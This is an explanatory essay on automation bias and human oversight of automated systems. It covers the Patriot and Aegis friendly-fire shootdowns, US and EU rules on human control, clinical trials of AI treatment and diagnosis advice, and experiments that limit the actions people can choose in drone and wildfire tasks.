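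In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the crew had even less control than in the Tornado case. A person decided to prepare the launchers, and that was enough for the computer to fire. The standby arrangement looked like management by consent, but it worked that way only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in. If the command centre did order the launch, as The Washington Post reports, the failure is more like the Tornado's, because a person chose to fire based on the information the system provided. The reports behind that choice agreed, but they came from the same type of radar and software, so they could share the same error.

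According to Riggs, another Patriot crew, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18's symbol change to a missile on its screen the same night. The crew was farther from the supposed threat and had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and held fire, although they had orders to launch. The account rests on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, a human decision saved that pilot because the crew had the data and the time to use it.

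### Hawley's diagnosis

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had changed the crews' job without changing how it prepared them for it. As Patriot became more automated, operators stopped controlling engagements themselves and instead supervised a computer that did. Bainbridge had described the difficulties of this kind of supervision in 1983.

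The Army's culture taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe training that covered facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but gave little practice in deciding what to do in a particular situation. Much of it consisted of learning a fixed response to each symbol. The Army also assigned inexperienced soldiers to key positions. Earlier tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this.

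Patriot's design made supervision harder. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, whereas Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many kinds of air traffic. In automatic mode, operators have few chances to influence an engagement. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but it needed the mode's speed against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and afterward trusted it too much. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces the Patriot shootdowns, and other military accidents, to software design decisions made decades earlier with little input from the systems' eventual users.

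Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, more than a decade before the shootdowns. His diagnosis explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. An officer who better understood the automatic mode would have known what the order to get ready would do. A better-trained crew facing the Tornado might have delayed firing, but would still have had no working identification signal and no wider picture of the airspace.

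Training was also hard to improve. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003. Hawley partly blamed inadequate training before the test, and reported in 2017 that similar incidents continued when tests departed from the script. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

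### Time pressure as an argument for and against automation

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, drew a general lesson in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She accepts high levels of automation for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail, but advises against them in time-critical work with many changing constraints, such as military command and air traffic control. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, she expects any decision aid to sometimes be wrong there, and people under time pressure are less likely to look for evidence that contradicts it.

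The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The board wanted operators to have more control.

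Even a rare error produces many false warnings when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. If, for illustration, one coalition flight in 2,000 had looked like a missile, there would have been about 20 false warnings alongside nine real ones, so fewer than one warning in three would have been right. In an attack by 200 missiles with the same 20 false warnings, about 91% would have been right. Whether a crew should trust the software could therefore depend on the war in which they use it.

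The case for automatic fire is that hesitation can also lead to deaths. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no one on the coalition side died in the attacks. Riggs reports that commanders credited one interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers. Despite his criticism, Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control directly. He also thinks that people supervising too closely could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrived at once.

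The first section's formula shows how strong this case can be. Nine of the eleven Patriot engagements by US units were against real missiles, so *r* was about 82%. Suppose that failing to stop a missile leads to ten times as many deaths as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Having a crew review each launch would then save lives only if *c* were more than 45 times *f*, the share of real missiles that the crew wrongly leaves alone. Even a crew that caught both mistakes would save lives only if it wrongly left alone fewer than one real missile in 45.

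The argument is much weaker for the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens a radar and the few people near it, so waiting puts fewer lives at risk. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that US crews engaged. The Army could have demanded stronger evidence for that type of target without slowing its response to ballistic missiles. But this would not have saved the F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

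After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission is given. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the coalition never found out how much harm the delay would have done.

### The comparison with the Navy's Aegis

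An organisation's habits can matter as much as the equipment. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both systems can track and engage targets with a high degree of automation. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army encouraged its crews to trust Patriot's automation, while the Navy's training and procedures kept its crews more closely involved in decisions.

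Hawley describes an Army plan to move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team in a battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers. The larger team would have a better picture of the airspace but would still have only a few seconds to use it.

The comparison doesn't prove that the Navy's approach caused better results. Ships carry larger crews and often face different threats, and accidental shootdowns are too rare to compare their rates reliably. The crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, also made a terrible mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

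In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the Navy blamed poor joint training with the rest of the strike group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A crew that makes its own decisions, without trusting a computer too much, can still misread the situation or fail to correct a colleague.

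### What US policy requires

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

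Most new weapons of that kind need special approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defensive systems, including those that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This exemption could cover something like Patriot's automatic mode.

Other parts of the directive address what went wrong in 2003. It requires realistic testing and adequate training. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's state, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A system that unexpectedly fires a missile after an order to get ready would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

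Such rules can still have little effect in practice. Hawley says that Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users considered the requirement met even if little more than someone sitting at the controls was involved.

The 2023 version of the directive still applied in early 2026, but the department set this policy itself and can change it without Congress. *Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal force by law. It argues that the spread of AI into many more military operations is a more urgent problem than fully autonomous weapons. A law that required only human approval would have been satisfied if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had pressed a button to fire.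 To help that crew, the law would also have had to require that they be given information that could show the computer was wrong.

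## Doctors choosing treatment from a computer's suggestions

The Patriot crews had little time to decide and almost nothing to check the computer against. Doctors can usually check a suggestion by examining the patient, ordering a test or asking a colleague, and they often have minutes or days to choose. Software may rank treatments or suggest a drug, but in normal practice treatment begins only when a clinician (a doctor or other health worker who treats patients) orders it. Most such software falls between levels 2 and 4 on the ten-level scale.

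### A suggested antidepressant

Doctors often find the right antidepressant by trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four drugs. A computer that predicted which drug would work could spare patients months of illness. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested what 220 clinicians in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists, would do with such predictions.

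In an online experiment, each clinician chose drugs for 17 imaginary patients. Every patient had already tried one common antidepressant without success and had a medical condition that made some other drugs unsuitable. The clinicians had no help with five of the patients. For the other twelve, the screen listed five drugs and highlighted one as the recommendation. It also showed, for each drug, the predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for at least three months and the risk that the patient would stop taking it.

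The researchers had made up the predictions so they could control the errors. Eight of the twelve recommendations were drugs that a panel of five specialists considered best for the patient, and four were drugs the panel considered poor. The panel also scored the clinicians' choices, giving 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with a wrong one. Chance could explain the small gain from correct recommendations, but the loss from wrong ones was statistically significant. With recommendations, both correct and wrong, clinicians averaged 0.356 over all twelve patients, almost the same as without them. A clinician who had always accepted the recommendation would have scored 0.667.

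The clinicians thus made little use of good advice, and bad advice still lowered their scores. Each right recommendation added 0.027 to the score and each wrong one took away 0.058, so eight right and four wrong recommendations roughly cancelled out. At those rates, the computer would have to be right more than about 68% of the time to raise the average score, and being right 90% of the time would raise it by only about 0.02.

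To make a recommendation wrong, the researchers changed only the highlighted drug, so the other four on the list were still reasonable choices. As with the ranked list in the command-post experiment, showing more options did not protect people from a bad one at the top.

Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped. One kind listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. Another gave rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient who sleeps badly. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

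| Explanation shown | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made correct recommendations measurably more useful. When recommendations were wrong, only the list of patient features lowered clinicians' scores significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone. The explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so this is weak evidence that a list of features is worse than a rule of thumb. It is better evidence that explaining a recommendation does not stop people from following a bad one.

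The clinicians were poor judges of their own performance. They were equally confident whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who reported no familiarity. Clinicians who reported more familiarity were also more confident and rated the recommendations as more helpful, but they scored lower.

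The low scores should be read with some caution. On average, the clinicians' unaided choices scored below what the panel called fair, which may mean that the clinicians prescribed badly or that the panel had unusual standards. All five specialists worked in the northeastern United States. But the lack of benefit is not unusual. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

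### Taking part of a suggestion

Many treatments have several parts, and a doctor can accept some parts of a computer's recommendation and change the rest. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied this in the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about how much of each to use.

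The researchers asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real hospital records. The clinicians made one decision alone and three with advice from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that learns from past patients which treatments were associated with survival. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours.

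Clinicians made the same overall choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice. They would have agreed with it 33% of the time without seeing it. Their comments showed four ways of using the advice:

- Seven clinicians ignored it in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated, which meant accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others.
- Three either followed the whole recommendation or disregarded it, depending on how sure they were.
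- Two always accepted at least part of it.

The researchers counted 45 of the 72 decisions as unaffected by the advice. Clinicians adopted all of it in 12 decisions and part of it in the other 15. One clinician agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Another preferred to start with fluids and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond.

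This was often sensible. Eleven of the clinicians wanted information that the AI did not have, such as whether raising the patient's legs improved circulation, which helps show whether more fluid will work. They also found some doses odd, and one said giving 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her".

A doctor who follows only part of a recommendation can end up with a treatment that the AI would not recommend. The model estimates how well a combination works, and a vasopressor dose that works well with a little fluid may not work well with a lot. A better display could let the doctor enter a modified plan and see how the model rates it. The doctor could then adjust the plan with more information, although the rating would only be as good as the model.

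This study doesn't show whether the clinicians should have followed the advice more often. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with common practice, and nobody had yet tested in real treatment whether following the AI Clinician saves lives. Explanations made the clinicians rate the advice as more useful but did not make them agree with it more.

### How a second drug changes the choice

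A list can affect a doctor's choice even if every option on it is acceptable. For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) sent 287 family doctors in Ontario a description of a patient with osteoarthritis. The patient had chronic hip pain, and the doctors had to decide whether to start a new medicine, according to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*. Half of the doctors could prescribe one drug, and the others could choose between two similar ones.

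When one drug was available, 72% of the doctors prescribed it, but when two were available, only 53% prescribed either. A doctor who thought the first drug was better than nothing could still have chosen it. Redelmeier and Shafir proposed that some doctors found it hard to choose between the two drugs and avoided choosing by prescribing neither.

If a designer adds a second good treatment to a list of options to give doctors more freedom, fewer patients might get any treatment. Redelmeier suggested that doctors check their decision by naming their second choice and confirming that the first is better. A screen could prompt them to do this, especially when the first choice is to do nothing.

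Later studies have not confirmed the effect. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, repeated the osteoarthritis scenario with 190 physicians and found that a second drug made no difference. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite effect in a randomised trial with 402 American doctors.

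The trial used an updated version of the hip scenario and a new one about back pain. In the new scenario, a doctor began to renew a prescription for an opioid and the computer suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. The share of doctors who switched was 30.5% with one alternative and 56.4% with two or more. In the hip scenario, the share who prescribed a drug rose from 57.5% with one option to 67.8% with two.

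Adding drugs also makes a careless participant more likely to pick one at random. Someone choosing at random would pick an alternative half the time when there was one and two-thirds of the time when there were two, a rise of about 17 percentage points. That could explain the hip result but not the opioid result, in which the share rose by about 25 points with exactly two alternatives. Offering three or four alternatives brought no clear further increase.

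Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may mentally group similar drugs, so several anti-inflammatories on a list look like an implicit recommendation for that type of treatment. They cite an experiment in which grouping aggressive treatments on one line and listing milder ones separately made doctors 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive one.

The 2025 trial is stronger evidence than the 1995 survey of family doctors because it was larger and its plan was registered in advance. It gives designers no reason to limit every list to one alternative. But both results mean that the number and grouping of options can change what patients receive, so designers need to test how doctors choose from a list, even if they used a mathematical method to shorten it.

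### Language models with planted errors

Doctors now also get advice from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models can suggest a diagnosis or treatment for almost any case and explain it fluently, which may make a mistake harder to notice. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested how well doctors cope with such mistakes, in a trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

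All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Half of the doctors could see the model's original advice. For the others, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

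Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases was probably about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the original advice improved the doctors' diagnoses.

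In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-5.1, released in November 2025. They again put errors into the advice for three of six cases, this time for all 72 doctors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, supplied by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

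The traffic light may work less well outside the experiment. Researchers had planted these errors, and other models could often detect them. When a model makes its own mistake, the others may make the same one, just as two Patriot batteries with the same kind of radar and software could both detect the same false target. A green light would then make the doctor more confident in bad advice.

Newer models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, so doctors would see far less bad advice than in either trial. The trials measure how much harm an error does, but they do not show whether a current model helps or harms overall.

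*Stuck on Suggestions*, the 2026 pathology experiment, used the AI's own errors instead of planted ones. In it, 28 experts used the AI, an image-recognition system, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They had judged the same images without it at least two weeks earlier. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common kind of genetic test. If a sample has too few tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

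In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the AI's right answer. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error in the percentages. Some of these experts might have changed their answers without AI, and the experiment did not include a second round of unaided estimates to check this.

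The experts moved halfway towards the AI's estimates, which the researchers describe as anchoring, or being drawn towards a number one has seen. A ten-second limit did not make them switch to wrong answers more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were off by an average of about 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### Advice in working clinics

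Experiments with written cases cannot show what happens to patients. The best evidence on that comes from Kenya, where the company Penda Health gave its clinics a tool named AI Consult. According to epocrates, the tool compared clinicians' notes with national guidelines as they typed and flagged possible mistakes. The clinician decided what to change. An earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

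*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at 16 of the clinics, run between April and July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without the tool. They saw 9,691 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool used GPT-4o, and interviewed an officer who said she would have missed a child's illness without it.

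Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the trial did not demonstrate one. The researchers found no sign that the tool caused serious harm.

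Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Officers seem to have often failed to make full use of good advice, and like the sepsis clinicians, they usually followed only part of it.

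However, the experts saw only the records, while the officers had seen the patients. A study in Nigeria suggests that this difference can matter a great deal. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers at two clinics examine 660 patients between January and May 2025. Each worker wrote a plan, received a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

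The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the patients and said the comments were helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The model seems to have made the plans read better without making them suit the patients much better. This may partly explain the improved notes in the Kenyan trial.

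Abaluck and colleagues also measured whether the workers could tell good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that helped, even though they had written their own plans first and had learned in training that the model could be wrong.

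If people accept good and bad suggestions at the same rate, their review reduces the benefit and the harm equally. Accepting a third of the suggestions, for example, gives a third of each. Better models would help health workers who review suggestions this way, but their review would still do little to separate good suggestions from bad. Workers with three years of training may also find it harder than specialists would to judge a model.

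### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI. This includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, and systems used to decide which emergency patients to treat first. A general chatbot that a doctor consults may not count as high-risk, because the classification depends on the maker's intended use.

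Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

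These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original Act set their start for August 2027, and an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delays it to August 2028. For the high-risk uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, the amendment delays the start from August 2026 to December 2027.

The legal scholar Johann Laux and others have asked how to make oversight under the Act work. Before the Act was passed, Ben Green sharply criticized such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. In Green's view, the rules then give false reassurance, because they allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and let the blame for errors fall on the person who was supposed to catch them. He would require an agency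 to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the planned oversight works, before using the algorithm.

Green wrote about governments, but the medical trials support his concern. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained to question the advice and could disregard it, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that debates about oversight usually focus on the professional and neglect the person whose life the decision affects. A patient may not know that a computer suggested the treatment, in which case they cannot ask why the doctor agreed with it.

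Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it does not assume these abilities but requires the maker to build a system that people can oversee effectively. Other articles require accuracy, testing and risk management, so the doctor is not the only safeguard. People's ability to catch errors also depends on design, as the 7.6-point gain from the traffic light suggests. And removing the doctor would lose what the doctor learns by examining the patient.

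This reply is convincing only if regulators treat "effectively" as something a maker has to demonstrate. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch, so a maker could appear to comply by adding a warning about automation bias and an override button. A maker could test this by giving trained doctors a mix of right and wrong advice and counting how often they correct the errors and how often they reject good suggestions. The follow-up trial in Pakistan tested a safeguard in much this way with only 72 doctors and six written cases.

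## Two experiments on how many options to offer

A designer who leaves the choice to a person still has to decide how many options to show. With a single option, the person can only accept or refuse it, while a long list takes time to read and gives more chances to choose badly. Experiments with doctors have produced conflicting results on whether offering a second drug makes them more likely to put off choosing. Two larger experiments, one about drones and one about forest fires, varied the options more systematically. In both, a computer removed some of the possible actions and people could choose only from the rest.

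### Saving a drone in seven seconds

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone that flew itself. Each person watched ten simulated flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, something went wrong, such as a failed camera, strong wind or an obstacle ahead, and a sound alerted the viewer. Ten seconds later, six actions replaced the video: fly higher, fly lower, go left, go right, land immediately, or land at a named place. The person had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all, and then learned whether the drone had survived.

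The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so the researchers could ask everyone about a failure. They excluded that flight from the accuracy scores.

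People with one selectable action saved almost every drone. They did significantly better than each of the other groups and decided faster. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly change overall accuracy or speed, which Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) call surprising in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks*. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical models.

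| Selectable actions | Drones saved by guessing | Drones saved at the start | Drones saved by flight 9 | Seconds to decide at the start | Seconds to decide by flight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | Almost all | Almost all | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Two | 50% | 48% | 62% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Four | 25% | 46% | 60% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Six | 17% | 33% | 61% | 4.1 | 3.6 |

The top row shows little about human judgement, because anyone who pressed the only working button saved the drone. The other rows are more informative when compared with guessing. People with two options started at about the rate expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. People with six started at twice the guessing rate and ended at more than three times that rate. By the ninth flight, people choosing between two actions did no better than those choosing among six.

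The likely reason is that the AI left the most tempting wrong actions on the screen. Faas and colleagues kept the ones that people had chosen most often in an earlier study of the same kind of flight, so the AI removed mistakes that few people would have made. Someone who sees trees ahead does not need a computer to rule out flying lower, but may need help deciding between flying higher and turning left. This made the experiment a hard test of short lists, but it may still be realistic, since the wrong answers that fool people can also be the hardest for an AI to rule out.

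### What a perfect aid can show

The AI was never wrong in the scored flights, so the group with one option was bound to look best. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy and that people would probably follow wrong recommendations too.

The table gives a rough idea of how often the AI would have to be right for a single option to be better than all six. If people accept whatever single action the AI leaves them, they save a drone as often as the AI is right. The group with all six actions saved about 61% by the ninth flight, so for these beginners a single option would still have been better if the AI had been right more than about 61% of the time. For a trained pilot who could save 95% of the drones unaided, the AI would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

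### How it feels to have one option

The participants also rated several statements from 1 to 7, including whether they could make their own decisions about preventing crashes. At the start, this sense of autonomy differed little with the number of selectable actions, averaging 4.3 with one and between 4.5 and 4.8 with more. By the ninth flight, it averaged 4.2 with one and between 4.8 and 5.1 with more.

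People's ratings of how meaningful they found the work followed a similar pattern. Among those offered one action, ratings fell from 5.0 to 4.7 by the ninth flight, and to 4.5 after the unavoidable crash in the tenth. In the other groups, they rose slightly, to between 5.2 and 5.4 by the ninth flight. Two options were enough to produce most of the difference. The number of options had no significant effect on how much people enjoyed the task, and those with one option found it less demanding than those with four or six.

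These changes appeared after about ten minutes of using the system. A real overseer might do the job for years and see very few emergencies, so the experiment cannot show whether the feeling of uselessness would deepen or level off.

Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. This doesn't show that a sense of control improves decisions, because success could also have increased the sense of control. People learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone, and those who often did had good reason to agree that they could prevent crashes.

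In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how the same participants explained the final crash. People who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than people with more options, and were less inclined to think they had caused it, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Again, people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

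This matters if an organisation employs an overseer partly so that someone will answer for accidents. A company could also abuse the effect by adding a second button that does nothing useful, which might make the overseer feel responsible without giving them any more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their own experiment contained one, since every participant could reject all the actions but doing so could not save the drone. Participants rejected them all in fewer than 2% of decisions.

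### Showing every action that is close to the best

The drone experiment fixed the number of options in advance, however hard the situation was. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) let the number vary with the AI's assessment of each situation. They had 1,600 people play 16,000 games of fighting a forest fire on a map of 100 squares.

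At each turn, the player puts out the fire in one burning square. The fire then spreads at random to neighbouring squares, more easily where the trees are dense. If the player leaves a square burning, it burns out after three turns. The score is the number of squares still green at the end, so a poor early choice can lead to the loss of many squares later.

The AI was a neural network that had trained on 150,000 simulated games. It gave each burning square a score, which estimated how well the rest of the game would go if the player treated that square next. The system rescaled these scores so that the best square had 1 and the worst had 0. The player could then select any square whose score was within a fixed distance of the best. That distance is called epsilon, written ε. Apart from the best square, which is always available, a square is available if

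scaled score + *W* ≥ 1 − ε,

where *W* is a small random amount, never negative, that the system draws afresh at each turn.

Suppose five burning squares have scaled scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0. Ignoring *W*, an ε of 0.10 sets the cut-off at 0.90, so the player can choose between two squares. An ε of 0.15 lowers the cut-off to 0.85 and adds a third. If ε is 0, only the best square remains and the AI is in effect playing alone. If ε is 1, all five are available and the player has no help. If the second-best square scored only 0.30 on another turn, the player would have one option with an ε of either 0.10 or 0.15. For the same ε, the player gets more options when the leading actions have similar scores.

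The random amount *W* makes the lists change gradually as ε changes. Without it, the third square would go from never appearing to always appearing when ε reached 0.12. In the experiment, *W* was the absolute value of a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the third square appears in about 5% of such turns if ε is 0.10, about 32% if it is 0.11, and all of them if it is 0.12.

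A drawback of rescaling is that it keeps the proportions between the scores but loses their size. The best and worst squares might differ by less than one tree-covered square in the final result at one turn, and by twenty at another. If the scores in between have the same proportions, the player gets the same freedom both times, although a bad choice loses far more tree-covered squares the second time. Straitouri and colleagues also used the same ε for every situation in the game, and they suggest that varying it by situation might give better results.

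### Finding the best setting by trial

The best value of ε depends on the players' skill as well as on the AI, so a designer cannot work it out in advance. Straitouri and colleagues treat the search for it as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces many machines with unknown payouts and tries to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. Here each value of ε is a machine, and each game played at that value is a coin spent on it.

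Their search works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play a few games at the midpoint of each, which means at 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Compare the average results, and discard any part of the range whose average is too far below the best.
3. Cut each remaining part in half and play more games at the new midpoints.
4. Continue until the games run out, then use the midpoint with the best average.

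With the researchers' settings, the search plays four games at each midpoint in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. It plays few games in the rough survey and most of them at the values that look promising.

The danger is that a very good ε might lie in a part that the search discards because its midpoint did badly. This is where the random amount helps. Straitouri and colleagues proved that, because the lists change gradually with ε, the average result can't change faster than some limit *L*. The search discards a part only if its average trails the best by more than

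(2 + *L*/2) × the width of the part.

This margin allows for luck in the games and for a better result elsewhere in the same part. As the parts get narrower, the margin shrinks, so the search becomes more selective.

The researchers tested the search on recorded games instead of live ones. They had collected 400 games at each value of ε, and they repeated the search 100 times by drawing results from these records. With the same number of games, the search came closer to the best setting than a simpler method that spread the games evenly over 100 values. But one run they show in detail had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played.

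A game company could run that many trials, but a fire service could not, and testing on real fires would mean fighting some of them with poor settings. It would need to do most of the search in a simulator. Straitouri and colleagues did part of their search this way, using simulated players based on a pilot study with 30 volunteers to decide which values of ε to test most closely.

### How much the person added

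At the best setting, an ε of about 0.1, people with the system did 29.65% better than people alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

The researchers measured performance by how many squares caught fire, so these percentages are roughly reductions in damage. For example, if people alone lost 50 squares in a game, they would lose about 35.2 with the system, and the AI alone would lose about 36.0. The AI therefore accounts for nearly all the improvement, and adding the person saves less than one more square per game.

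The difference from the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But choosing the best of several dozen settings and measuring its advantage on the same games tends to exaggerate the advantage. Testing the chosen ε on new games would give a fairer estimate. Several neighbouring values of ε also beat the AI, which is evidence in the system's favour.

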